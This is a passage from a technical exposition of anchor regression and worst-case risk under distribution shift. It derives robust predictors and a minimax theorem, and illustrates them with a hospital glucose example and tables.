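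### The minimiser

The robust risk is a quadratic function of $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$-2(\Sigma_\eta + M)(\beta^* - b) - 2\Sigma_{\eta\xi} = 0 ,$$

and solving for $b$ gives the robust predictor

$$b_M = \beta^* + (M + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi} .$$

It is unique if the covariate noise varies in every direction, because $\Sigma_\eta + M$ is then positive definite. Putting $\beta^* - b_M = -(M + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ back into the robust risk gives the minimax risk, the smallest worst-case risk that any linear predictor can have:

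$$R_M(b_M) = \sigma_\xi^2 - \Sigma_{\eta\xi}^\top(M + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi} .$$

A shorter derivation of $b_M$ uses the fact that a random shift with second-moment matrix $M$ is the worst case for every predictor. The minimax problem is therefore ordinary least squares in an environment with that shift. There $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top] = \Sigma_\eta + M$ and $\mathbb{E}[XY] = (\Sigma_\eta + M)\beta^* + \Sigma_{\eta\xi}$, so the least squares formula $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]^{-1}\mathbb{E}[XY]$ gives $b_M$. Training data may not determine $\beta^*$, but for certain choices of $M$ anchor regression can find the minimiser without knowing $\beta^*$.

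### Confounding that still helps prediction

The second term of $b_M$ is a confounding bias in the sense used in the background section. Someone estimating the effect of glucose on illness would try to remove it, but it is useful for prediction because, in an unshifted environment, $X = \eta$ and $\Sigma_\eta^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ is the coefficient of the best linear prediction of $\xi$ from the covariates.

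Where shifts occur, a high glucose reading may come from the shift, which carries no information about $\xi$, so the best coefficient for predicting $\xi$ from $X$ shrinks to $(M + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$. If $M$ and $\Sigma_\eta$ are diagonal, and a covariate has noise variance $s$ and largest mean squared shift $m$, the bound multiplies that covariate's confounding term by $s/(s+m)$. The term is halved when $m = s$ and reduced to a tenth when $m = 9s$.

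With correlated covariates, protection against shifts in one of them can raise the weight on another. Let heart rate $X_2$ be a second sign of illness that has no effect on severity:

$$X_1 = A_1 + H + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = H + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + 2H + \varepsilon_Y ,$$

where $H$ and the three noises are independent standard normal variables. Only glucose shifts, with $\mathbb{E}[A_1^2] \le m$. Here $\Sigma_\eta$ has 2 on its diagonal and 1 off it, $\Sigma_{\eta\xi} = (2, 2)$, and the robust predictor is

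$$b_M = \Big(1 + \frac{2}{3+2m},\ \frac{2(1+m)}{3+2m}\Big) .$$

The minimax coefficient vector is about $(1.67, 0.67)$ without shifts and about $(1.18, 0.91)$ at $m = 4$, and it approaches $(1, 1)$ for very large $m$. As $m$ grows, the glucose coefficient loses its confounding term, and the predictor relies more on heart rate to indicate illness because heart rate does not shift. The minimax risk rises from 2.33 to only 3, whereas the causal coefficient $(1, 0)$ has a risk of 5.

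### No shifts, very large shifts and the levelling-off of the risk

With $M = 0$ the robust predictor is $\beta^* + \Sigma_\eta^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$, which is OLS on unshifted data. If $M$ grows in every direction, so that its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ goes to infinity, then $b_M$ tends to $\beta^*$, because its second term has length at most $\|\Sigma_{\eta\xi}\|/\lambda$. The heart-rate example has a different limit because its $M$ grows in only one direction. More generally, if $M = \gamma T$ for a fixed matrix $T$ and $\gamma$ grows, the limit minimises the unshifted risk among all predictors with $T(\beta^* - b) = 0$. These predictors agree with the causal coefficient in the directions that shift, but can differ from it in the others to make use of confounding.

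The minimax risk never exceeds $\sigma_\xi^2$, the risk of the causal coefficient. It equals $\sigma_\xi^2 - \Sigma_{\eta\xi}^\top\Sigma_\eta^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$ when there are no shifts, then rises and levels off as the bound loosens, with limit $\sigma_\xi^2$ if $M$ grows in every direction. The largest possible increase, $\Sigma_{\eta\xi}^\top\Sigma_\eta^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$, is the part of the response noise's variance that a linear function of the covariate noise can explain, so when confounding is weak, even complete protection against shifts adds little to the risk.

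A fixed predictor $b$ does not have this property if it differs from $\beta^*$ in a direction that shifts, because $R_{\gamma T}(b)$ then grows linearly in $\gamma$. The simulations in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* show both patterns. The training environments had random mean shifts, and the test shifts pointed in the same directions with increasing strength. The worst-case error of OLS increased linearly with that strength, while the error of anchor regression, refitted for the correct strength each time, levelled off.

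### The two-hospital example

In the one-covariate example from Rothenhäusler and colleagues, where $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$ and $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$, the covariate noise $H + \varepsilon_X$ has variance 2, the response noise $2H + \varepsilon_Y$ has variance 5, and their covariance is 2. If the test hospital's shift has squared size at most $\gamma$, the robust risk is

$$R_\gamma(b) = (2+\gamma)(1-b)^2 + 4(1-b) + 5 ,$$

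and the general formulas give

$$b_\gamma = 1 + \frac{2}{2+\gamma}, \qquad R_\gamma(b_\gamma) = 5 - \frac{4}{\gamma+2} .$$

| Bound $\gamma$ on the squared shift | Largest fixed shift | Best coefficient | Minimax risk | Risk of that coefficient without a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.67 | 3.67 | 3.22 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.29 | 4.43 | 4.02 |
| ∞ | unlimited | 1 | 5 | 5 |

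Each coefficient also comes from a regression on the training data. Subtracting each hospital's means from $X$ and $Y$ removes the shift, and a regression on what remains gives 2. OLS on the pooled data gives 1.67, which is minimax for $\gamma = 1$ because the training shifts have a second moment of 1. So OLS already has some robustness to shifts as large as those between the two hospitals. Anchor regression with strength 5 gives 1.29, and two-stage least squares, with the hospital as instrument, gives the causal coefficient. The coefficient of 1.38 that was best for a shift of 1.8 also fits the formula, with $\gamma = 1.8^2 = 3.24$.

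The minimax risk completes half of its rise from 3 to 5 by $\gamma = 2$, while going from $\gamma = 5$ to unlimited shifts adds only 0.57. The last column of the table rises more steeply at that end. Moving from $\gamma = 5$ to complete protection raises the risk by almost a full unit in a hospital that turns out to have no shift.

### Is a worst-case guarantee too pessimistic?

Most hospitals that adopt the risk score may differ only slightly from those that supplied the data. A predictor built for the worst hospital then does worse than necessary in most of them. If the typical shift in the two-hospital example is half a unit, the risk is 3.22 with the best coefficient for that shift, 3.33 with OLS, 4.04 with the coefficient for $\gamma = 5$, and 5 with the causal coefficient.

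Rothenhäusler and colleagues themselves raise this objection to the causal coefficient. They argue that perturbations in practice are seldom arbitrarily large, and that a guarantee covering arbitrarily large ones sacrifices accuracy on data with small or moderate ones. Kostin, Gnecco and Yang also consider shifts of arbitrary direction and strength unrealistic, and note that ordinary regression can do better than methods designed for such shifts.

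The bound $M$ sets how pessimistic the predictor is. A small $M$ gives nearly the OLS predictor for unshifted data, and a large $M$ gives nearly the causal coefficient. The same formula for $b_M$ also minimises average risk. The risk depends on the shift only through $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$, so someone who knows the second moment of the shifts across a population of hospitals can minimise the average risk over that population by using $b_M$ with $M$ equal to that second moment. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) proves a similar equivalence for its targeted version of anchor regression, whose objective is both an expected loss over shifts with a known mean and covariance and a worst-case loss over fixed shifts in an ellipsoid.

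I would not say this disposes of the objection, because no single $M$ suits every purpose when large shifts are rare.

 Suppose 95% of hospitals have no shift and 5% have a shift of 4 units. The average squared shift is 0.8, and the largest is 16. The two bounds lead to these risks:

| Bound $\gamma$ | Coefficient | Unshifted hospitals | Shifted hospitals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 3.16 | 11.33 | 3.57 |
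| 16 | 1.11 | 4.58 | 4.78 | 4.59 |

The choice between the rows depends on whether better predictions in nineteen hospitals can make up for very poor ones in the twentieth. A similar trade-off is probably acceptable for a film recommender. It is much harder to justify for a score that decides who gets an intensive-care bed, and Kostin and colleagues give safety-critical applications as the main reason for wanting a small worst-case risk. The example also shows that a bound on the average squared shift across hospitals limits only their average risk, so limiting the risk in each hospital requires a bound on each hospital's own shift.

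A compromise is to protect a chosen share of hospitals. Suppose each hospital has a fixed shift $v$, and these shifts are normally distributed across hospitals with mean zero and covariance $T$. A hospital's risk is then the unshifted risk plus $(v^\top\Delta)^2$, where $v^\top\Delta$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\Delta^\top T\Delta$. The square of a standard normal variable is below 3.84 with probability 95%, so the 95% quantile of the risk across hospitals equals the robust risk with $M = 3.84\,T$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues derive this interpretation of the strength parameter. The factor is about 0.45 for the median and 1 for the 68% quantile. With $T = 1$ and the noise of the two-hospital example, minimising the 95% quantile gives a coefficient of 1.34, and 95% of hospitals have a risk of at most 4.32.

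Guarding against shifts in directions that do not occur can increase the risk as much as overestimating the size of the shifts. In the heart-rate example, a bound of $m = 4$ on glucose shifts alone gives a minimax risk of 2.82. If the modeller also guards against heart-rate shifts of the same size, with $M = 4I$, the predictor becomes about $(1.29, 0.29)$ and the minimax risk rises to 3.86. If only glucose then shifts, with a second moment of 4, this predictor has a risk of 3.53, which is 0.71 higher than that of the predictor designed for glucose shifts alone.

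### What knowledge could set the bound

A modeller who knows nothing about the test environment can take $M$ to be a large multiple of the identity matrix, which gives a coefficient close to the causal one. Usually the modeller knows more. For example, a new hospital that treats many diabetic patients may have average glucose up to 3 units higher, with no reason to expect a change in the other covariates. If glucose does not influence the other covariates, the corresponding $M$ has $3^2 = 9$ in the diagonal entry for glucose and zeros elsewhere. If it does, the direction of the shift has to include those effects. When the direction is only approximately known, adding a small multiple of the identity to $M$ gives some protection against shifts in other directions.

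Anchor regression uses another guide, the past variation between environments. This is reasonable if future hospitals differ from one another in much the same ways as past ones did.

If the predictor has an intercept, $M$ need not include all of an anticipated shift. Let the prediction be $a + X^\top b$, and let the test shift have mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$. Choosing $a = \mu^\top(\beta^* - b)$ cancels the average error, so the risk contains $S$ in place of $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top] = S + \mu\mu^\top$. If a hospital in the one-covariate example is known to have a shift of exactly 4, the prediction $2X - 4$ has a risk of 3, the same as with no shift. Without the intercept, the best coefficient is 1.11, with a risk of 4.78. Most of the extra risk from robustness therefore comes from not knowing the shift, though the correction requires knowing $\beta^*$ in the direction of $\mu$. Targeted anchor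 regression can similarly use prior knowledge to centre the robustness set on an expected shift in the anchors instead of on zero, or to widen the set in chosen directions.

Covariates from the test hospital are often available before any outcomes are. Kostin and colleagues suggest using these unlabelled data to compute $M = \mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$. This bound is valid but loose, because $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top] = \mathbb{E}[AA^\top] + \Sigma_\eta$ also includes the covariate noise. In a one-covariate hospital with no shift, it gives $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1.5 and a risk of 3.5, when 3 is possible. If the training data include an unshifted environment, the covariates there have covariance matrix $\Sigma_\eta$, and subtracting this matrix from $\mathbb{E}[XX^\top]$ gives $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$, up to sampling error. If the shift comes from the patients and not from a miscalibrated meter, the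 robust predictor for $M = \mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$ is the best linear predictor without an intercept in the test hospital.

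## Anchor regression: estimating the robust predictor from observed variation

The formula for the robust predictor contains the causal coefficient and the covariance between covariate noise and response noise, and training data often determine neither. Anchor regression avoids having to estimate them by making the bound on test shifts proportional to the second moment of the training shifts. One can then compute the worst-case risk of any linear predictor from the training data alone.

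The method needs an anchor, an observed variable that drives variation in the training data and is not caused by any of the other variables. It can be a label, such as the hospital or the laboratory batch, or a number, such as the date of admission. The drugs a patient receives do not qualify, because clinicians choose them based on how ill the patient is. From here on, $A$ without a subscript denotes the anchor, and $v$ denotes the test shift.

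### The objective

Write $r_b = Y - X^\top b$ for the residual of a predictor $b$. Its projection $P_A r_b$ is the part that a linear function of the anchor explains. Rothenhäusler and colleagues define the anchor regression coefficient as

$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r_b - P_A r_b)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r_b)^2\big] .$$

OLS gives both terms the same weight. A strength $\gamma$ above 1 puts more weight on errors that vary systematically with the anchor.

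The objective is easiest to read when the anchor is an environment label. Let $w_e$ be the share of the training data that comes from environment $e$, and let $\mu_e(b)$ and $\sigma_e^2(b)$ be the mean and variance of the residual there. The projection replaces each residual by the mean for its environment, so the objective becomes

$$\sum_e w_e\,\sigma_e^2(b) + \gamma\sum_e w_e\,\mu_e(b)^2 .$$

This notation is from Londschien (2026). *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts* replaces the second average with an average over the worst environments. The risk in environment $e$ is $\sigma_e^2(b) + \mu_e(b)^2$. If a score is 2 points too low on average in one hospital, this error adds $4\gamma$ times the hospital's share of the patients to the objective, compared with 4 times its share under OLS.

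In the two-hospital example, the mean residuals are $\pm(1-b)$, and the variance within each hospital is $2(1-b)^2 + 4(1-b) + 5$. The objective is therefore $(2+\gamma)(1-b)^2 + 4(1-b) + 5$, which is the robust risk $R_\gamma(b)$ from the previous section.

If the environments differ a lot in size, a few large ones can dominate the penalty. In that case, Rothenhäusler and colleagues usually advise giving every environment the same weight. Equal weighting also changes which shifts the predictor protects against. Suppose one of ten hospitals has 5% of the patients and a mean glucose 4 units above the average. It contributes $0.05 \cdot 16 = 0.8$ to the second moment of the training shifts under the original weights, but $0.1 \cdot 16 = 1.6$ under equal weights if the overall average stays about the same.

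Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a closed form. Split each second moment into a part $W$ from what remains after projection and a part $T$ from the projections:

$$W_{XX} = \mathbb{E}\big[(X - P_AX)(X - P_AX)^\top\big], \qquad T_{XX} = \mathbb{E}\big[P_AX\,(P_AX)^\top\big],$$

and define $W_{XY}$ and $T_{XY}$ in the same way, with $Y$ in place of the second $X$. Then, if the inverse exists,

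$$b^\gamma = (W_{XX} + \gamma\,T_{XX})^{-1}(W_{XY} + \gamma\,T_{XY}) .$$

### The main theorem and its proof

Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume the linear structural model from the section on additive shifts, but let the anchor act on any of the variables:

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} = B\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \\ H \end{pmatrix} + \varepsilon + GA .$$

The matrix $G$ holds the direct effects of the anchor on the covariates, the response and the hidden variables. (They write $M$ for it, but here $M$ is the bound on shifts.) The noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $A$. In the test environment, a shift $v$ replaces $GA$, while $B$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ stay the same. Since $X$ and $Y$ have mean zero over the training data, $v = 0$ describes an average environment. For example, if two equally large hospitals have mean glucose levels of 5 and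 7, their shifts are $-1$ and $+1$ around the overall mean of 6.

**Theorem.** For every predictor $b$ and every $\gamma \ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_b - P_A r_b)^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r_b)^2\big] = \max_{v\,:\;vv^\top \preceq\, \gamma\, G\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,G^\top}\ \mathbb{E}_v\big[r_b^2\big] ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the expectation in a test environment with shift $v$.

*Proof.* Solving the structural equations with $C = (I - B)^{-1}$ gives $(X, Y, H) = C(\varepsilon + GA)$ in training and $C(\varepsilon + v)$ in the test environment. The residual is a linear function of these variables, with weights $-b$ on $X$, 1 on $Y$ and 0 on $H$. Let $c_b$ be the product of $C^\top$ with that vector of weights. Then

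$$r_b = c_b^\top\varepsilon + c_b^\top GA \ \text{ in training}, \qquad r_b = c_b^\top\varepsilon + c_b^\top v \ \text{ in the test environment}.$$

The noise is uncorrelated with the anchor, so its projection on $A$ is zero. The term $c_b^\top GA$ is linear in $A$, so the projection leaves it unchanged. Hence $P_A r_b = c_b^\top GA$ and $r_b - P_A r_b = c_b^\top\varepsilon$.

In the test environment the cross term vanishes because $\varepsilon$ has mean zero, and the risk is

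$$\mathbb{E}_v[r_b^2] = \mathbb{E}\big[(c_b^\top\varepsilon)^2\big] + (c_b^\top v)^2 .$$

The first term equals $\mathbb{E}[(r_b - P_A r_b)^2]$. For the second, the constraint on $v$ gives

$$(c_b^\top v)^2 = c_b^\top vv^\top c_b \le \gamma\,c_b^\top G\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,G^\top c_b = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r_b)^2\big] .$$

Let $K = \gamma\,G\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,G^\top$. The shift $v = Kc_b/\sqrt{c_b^\top Kc_b}$ satisfies the constraint by the Cauchy–Schwarz argument of the previous section and attains the bound. If $c_b^\top Kc_b = 0$, the bound is zero and $v = 0$ attains it. $\square$

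The same proof covers random shifts independent of $\varepsilon$, with $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]$ in place of $vv^\top$. Because the equality holds for every $b$, a predictor that minimises the objective also minimises the worst-case risk.

### Why the causal coefficient can stay unknown

The objective contains only $X$, $Y$ and $A$, so computing it requires neither $B$ nor $G$ nor the hidden variables. To see what happens to $\beta^*$, suppose the anchor acts only on the covariates, as in the additive shift model. The covariate shifts in training then have second moment $T_{XX}$, and

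$$W_{XX} = \Sigma_\eta, \qquad W_{XY} = \Sigma_\eta\beta^* + \Sigma_{\eta\xi}, \qquad T_{XY} = T_{XX}\beta^* .$$

Inserting these into the closed form gives $b^\gamma = \beta^* + (\gamma T_{XX} + \Sigma_\eta)^{-1}\Sigma_{\eta\xi}$, the robust predictor $b_M$ for $M = \gamma T_{XX}$. In a direction without training shifts, the data determine only the sum $\Sigma_\eta\beta^* + \Sigma_{\eta\xi}$, and computing the predictor requires only this sum.

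In the heart-rate example, suppose there are two training hospitals, one with mean glucose one unit above the overall average and the other one unit below. Within hospitals, both covariates have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, while their covariances with severity are $W_{XY} = (4, 3)$. Glucose is the only covariate whose mean differs between hospitals, so $T_{XX} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ and $T_{XY} = (1, 0)$. At $\gamma = 4$ the closed form gives about $(1.18, 0.91)$, which matches the result derived from the structural equations in the previous section.

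In that example heart rate has no effect on severity. Suppose instead that a faster heart rate does make patients sicker, with $\beta^* = (1, 0.5)$, and that confounding is weaker, with $\Sigma_{\eta\xi} = (1.5, 1)$ and $\sigma_\xi^2 = 3.5$. All the second moments of the training data stay the same, so if the noise is Gaussian, we cannot distinguish the two cases with any amount of data from these hospitals. Anchor regression returns the same predictor in both, with the same worst-case risk under glucose shifts. The predictor's risk differs between the cases only if heart rate itself shifts, and anchor regression on data from these hospitals does not protect against that.

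### From partialling out to instrumental variables

Since the mean square of the residual is the sum of the two parts, one can also write the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}[r_b^2] + (\gamma - 1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A r_b)^2\big] ,$$

which is the OLS loss plus a multiple of the two-stage least squares loss. In this form *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (2020) relates anchor regression to the k-class estimators of econometrics, an older family with the same algebra but a different purpose, the estimation of structural coefficients.

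At $\gamma = 0$, differences between environments do not affect the objective. To minimize it, we subtract from $X$ and $Y$ the parts that the anchor explains, then regress what is left of $Y$ on what is left of $X$. This procedure is called partialling out. *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) notes that it is equivalent to regressing $Y$ on $X$ and $A$ together. If the anchors are hospital labels, this means fitting a separate intercept for each hospital. The resulting predictor is minimax when the test environment has no shift.

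At $\gamma = 1$ anchor regression is OLS, so OLS is robust to shifts bounded by the second moment of the training shifts in general, as it was in the two-hospital example. Values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 protect against smaller shifts. As $\gamma$ goes to infinity, $b^\gamma$ tends to the two-stage least squares coefficient, if that coefficient is unique.

Two-stage least squares has no unique solution when there are fewer anchors than covariates. Anchor regression generally has one, because at any finite $\gamma > 0$ its objective also depends on how the covariates vary within environments. In the heart-rate example, every predictor with a glucose coefficient of 1 makes the penalty zero, whatever its heart-rate coefficient, but $b^\gamma$ still has the single limit $(1, 1)$ found in the previous section.

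### Least squares on transformed data

To compute the estimate, let $\mathbf{X}$ and $\mathbf{Y}$ hold the training data, one row per patient, and let $\Pi$ be the matrix that projects onto the columns of the anchor data. Define

$$\tilde{\mathbf{X}} = (I - \Pi)\mathbf{X} + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi\mathbf{X}, \qquad \tilde{\mathbf{Y}} = (I - \Pi)\mathbf{Y} + \sqrt{\gamma}\,\Pi\mathbf{Y} ,$$

and run ordinary least squares of $\tilde{\mathbf{Y}}$ on $\tilde{\mathbf{X}}$. This works because the two parts of the transformed residual are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to

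$$\|(I - \Pi)(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2 + \gamma\,\|\Pi(\mathbf{Y} - \mathbf{X}b)\|^2 ,$$

the sample version of the objective.

With hospital labels, the transformation keeps each patient's deviation from the hospital mean and multiplies the mean itself by $\sqrt{\gamma}$. At $\gamma = 9$, a patient with a glucose of 1.5 in a hospital with a mean of 1 gets the value $0.5 + 3 \cdot 1 = 3.5$. The hospital means of both glucose and severity end up three times as far apart as in the original data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues therefore interpret the transformed data as artificially perturbed data. They also warn against using the p-values and confidence intervals from this regression.

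The formulas assume centred variables, so one subtracts the overall means from $X$, $Y$ and $A$, fits $\hat b$, and sets the intercept to the mean of $Y$ minus the mean prediction. Londschien shows that adding a constant column to both the covariates and the anchors gives the same answer. The transformation is used only to fit $\hat b$. A prediction for a new patient uses the original covariates and does not require the anchor, so the new hospital needs no label of its own.

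### Anchors that are not valid instruments

The proof of the theorem does not require the anchor to be a valid instrument. The rows of $G$ that belong to $Y$ and $H$ can take any values, so the robustness set can include shifts in the response and the hidden variables. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example with two measured genes, whose activities are $X$ and $Y$, and an unobserved third gene that regulates both. A change of experimental batch may affect any of the three. Their model allows every combination of arrows from the anchor and among the three variables, which gives 512 causal graphs even in this small example.

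One gives up the causal interpretation of the coefficient. The table shows three versions of the two-hospital example. All three have a causal coefficient of 1 and the same within-hospital relationship, but the hospitals differ in other respects.

| How the hospitals differ | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ (OLS) | $\gamma = 5$ | $\gamma \to \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose only | 2 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 1 |
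| Glucose, and nursing that lowers severity by half a point for each unit of extra glucose | 2 | 1.50 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Illness severity $H$ | 2 | 2.33 | 2.71 | 3 |

The hospital is a valid instrument only in the first row, which is also the only row where the limit equals the causal coefficient. In the second row, the coefficient passes through 1 at $\gamma = 4$, but nothing in the data distinguishes this value of $\gamma$ from others.

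The limits in the other rows are still useful for prediction. With a coefficient of 0.50, the risk in the nursing example is 7.5 in every hospital where glucose and nursing differ from the average in the same proportion as in training. The causal coefficient has a lower risk, $5 + t^2/4$, when the glucose shift $t$ is below about 3.2. The guarantee doesn't cover a hospital with high glucose and average nursing, because the two always shifted together in the training data.

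The matrix $G$ determines which combinations of shifts the guarantee covers. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compare two cases with a covariate and a hidden variable. With a single anchor whose effects are 1 on the covariate and 2 on the hidden variable, the robustness set contains only shifts in that ratio, and increasing $\gamma$ only allows larger ones. If a second anchor acts on the covariate alone, the set is an ellipse that grows with $\gamma$ and eventually covers any given combination. More anchors can protect against more kinds of shift, but they can also make the predictor needlessly conservative if some of those shifts never occur in the test data.

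### A shift in the hidden confounder

In the simulation where Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden confounder by $t$, the causal coefficient did worse than OLS, partialling out and anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ at every $t$ they plotted. Partialling out and OLS were slightly better than anchor regression for small shifts, but anchor regression was best for medium and large ones, and its error rose only slowly as the shift grew.

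The third row of the table above, where the training hospitals differ in $H$, leads to the same ordering. For a test hospital whose patients are sicker by $t$, the risk formula from the section on additive shifts gives these values:

| Coefficient | $t = 0$ | $t = 1$ (as in training) | $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, $b = 1$ | 5.00 | 9.00 | 41.00 |
| Partialling out, $b = 2$ | 3.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 |
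| OLS, $b \approx 2.33$ | 3.22 | 3.67 | 7.22 |
| Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$, $b \approx 2.71$ | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.76 |

In a sicker patient population, glucose rises by 1 and severity by 3 for each unit of $H$, so a glucose coefficient near 3 closely predicts the change in severity. Anchor regression moves the coefficient towards 3 because the training hospitals already differed in this way.

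### The projectability condition

Making the penalty zero means finding one $b$ for which the mean residual is the same in every environment. This amounts to solving the linear system

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A, X)\,b = \mathrm{Cov}(A, Y) ,$$

which has a solution exactly when adding the column $\mathrm{Cov}(A, Y)$ to the matrix $\mathrm{Cov}(A, X)$ does not raise its rank. Rothenhäusler and colleagues call this the projectability condition. It holds whenever $\mathrm{Cov}(A, X)$ has full rank and there are no more anchors than covariates. For labels, the number of anchors is the number of environments minus one. With more anchors than that, the condition restricts how the anchors may affect the response, and one can test it on data.

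It can fail with just three equally large hospitals and one covariate. Suppose the hospitals' mean glucose levels are $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and their mean severities are $-1$, $1$ and $0$. No line through the origin passes through all three points, so something other than glucose must differ between the hospitals. A coefficient of 0.5 minimizes the penalty, but still leaves an average squared mean residual of 0.5. Every coefficient therefore has a worst-case risk of at least $0.5\gamma$, and no predictor has bounded risk under arbitrarily large shifts of the kinds that $G$ describes.

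If the condition holds, the limit $b^{\infty}$ of the path makes the penalty zero. In the notation of the proof, this means $c_b^\top G = 0$ (assuming $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$ is invertible), so any shift that is a combination of the columns of $G$ cancels out of the residual. The residual then has the same distribution, not just the same mean square, under all such shifts, however large.

The limit is also replicable. Suppose a second study has the same $B$ and $G$ but different shifts, and its noise covariance is a constant multiple of the first study's. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that $b^{\infty}$ is the same in both studies, provided that $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$ is invertible in each. If the two hospitals in the one-covariate example were twice as far apart, the OLS coefficient would fall from 1.67 to 1.33, but the limit would still be 1.

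### When the two ends of the path agree

Rothenhäusler and colleagues call a coefficient vector anchor stable if $b^\gamma$ is the same for every $\gamma$. It is enough to check that $b^0 = b^{\infty}$, because this vector then minimises both terms of the objective separately, and therefore any weighted sum of them.

If the linear model and projectability hold and $\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]$ is invertible, agreement implies that $b^0$ has the same risk under every shift in the column span of $G$, and that an OLS regression in any environment with such a shift would give $b^0$ again. Both statements concern prediction and hold even if $b^0$ has no causal meaning.

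Rothenhäusler and colleagues add three assumptions to reach a causal conclusion. The causal graph has no loops, at least one anchor acts directly on each covariate, and partial correlations are zero only where the graph's structure makes them zero. This last assumption, a linear version of faithfulness, excludes effects that happen to cancel. Under these assumptions, if $b^0$ and $b^{\infty}$ agree, no hidden variable confounds $X$ and $Y$, and the coefficients measure the effect on $Y$ of setting the covariates to given values.

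Dropping either of the last two assumptions can make the causal conclusion false. Let the hospital raise severity directly by as much as it raises glucose:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + A + 2H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

The within-hospital coefficient and the ratio of the differences between the hospital means are both 2, so $b^\gamma = 2$ for every $\gamma$. The causal coefficient is still 1. The confounding bias within hospitals happens to equal the direct effect of the hospital, a coincidence of the kind that faithfulness rules out. The statements about prediction still hold. The risk is 3 for any shift that moves glucose and severity together as in training, but $3 + t^2$ if glucose alone rises by $t$.

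The other failure needs no coincidence. Suppose glucose has no hidden confounder, and heart rate is a sign of illness that does not differ between the hospitals:

$$X_1 = A + \varepsilon_1, \qquad X_2 = H + \varepsilon_2, \qquad Y = X_1 + 2H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

The coefficients are $(1, 1)$ at both ends of the path, even though heart rate has no effect on severity. No anchor acts on heart rate, so the data contain no variation that could show that its coefficient is non-causal.

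I would therefore use anchor stability to screen for coefficients worth a closer look, roughly as Rothenhäusler and colleagues propose for large numbers of candidate effects. In a finite sample the estimates at the two ends never agree exactly, and a real difference between them may go undetected in a small study. Rothenhäusler and colleagues state the causal conclusion in the abstract of their 2019 preprint, but in the abstract of the 2021 journal version they mention only that the OLS coefficients are invariant under certain changes of distribution.

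### Noise that differs between environments

Rothenhäusler and colleagues state the theorem for noise that is independent of the anchor, which rules out the earlier example of a referral hospital with more varied illness. Londschien proves that the noise only needs to be uncorrelated with the anchor. This is enough because the proof above uses independence only to conclude that the projection of $\varepsilon$ on $A$ is zero. The variance and correlations of the noise can therefore differ between environments.

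When the anchors are environment labels, the weaker condition can always be satisfied. If the mean of the noise differs between hospitals, one can count the difference as part of the anchor's effect $GA$, and the remaining noise has mean zero in each hospital. An assumption about the test environment still matters, because the theorem gives the risk in a hypothetical hospital whose noise follows the pooled distribution of the noise in all the training hospitals.

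That hypothetical hospital can differ from every real one. Suppose two equally large hospitals differ in glucose as before, and $H$ has variance 1 in the ordinary hospital and 2 in the referral hospital. The causal coefficient, still the limit of the path, has a risk of 5 in the ordinary hospital and 9 in the referral hospital. The theorem gives a worst-case risk of 7 for this coefficient at every strength $\gamma$. The referral hospital's shift lies inside the robustness set for every $\gamma \ge 1$, but the coefficient's risk there exceeds the theorem's worst case by 2.

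Londschien regards the averaging as an advantage over methods that minimise the risk in the worst training environment. Those methods can give a hospital extra weight because its patients are hard to predict, even if it has no shift. Anchor regression penalises only the mean residuals, so a hospital's influence on the penalty depends on its shift and its share of the data, not on its noise. This is a good reason to use averaged noise to fit the predictor, but it does not justify quoting the resulting worst-case risk to the referral hospital.

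## How strong a shift the guarantee tolerates in directions seen in training

A modeller has to choose the strength $\gamma$ before seeing the test hospital, where the shift may be stronger or weaker than planned. Let $s$ be the true strength, so that the test shift $v$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq s\,G\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top]\,G^\top$. However large $s$ is, this bound allows only shifts in directions in which the training environments differed.

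### Risk beyond the planned strength

The theorem in the previous section holds for every predictor and every strength, so one can fit a predictor at strength $\gamma$ and evaluate it at strength $s$. Write $W(b) = \mathbb{E}[(r_b - P_Ar_b)^2]$ for the first term of the anchor objective and $T(b) = \mathbb{E}[(P_Ar_b)^2]$ for the anchor penalty. The worst-case risk of the fitted predictor $b^\gamma$ at true strength $s$ is

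$$R_s(b^\gamma) = W(b^\gamma) + s\,T(b^\gamma) .$$

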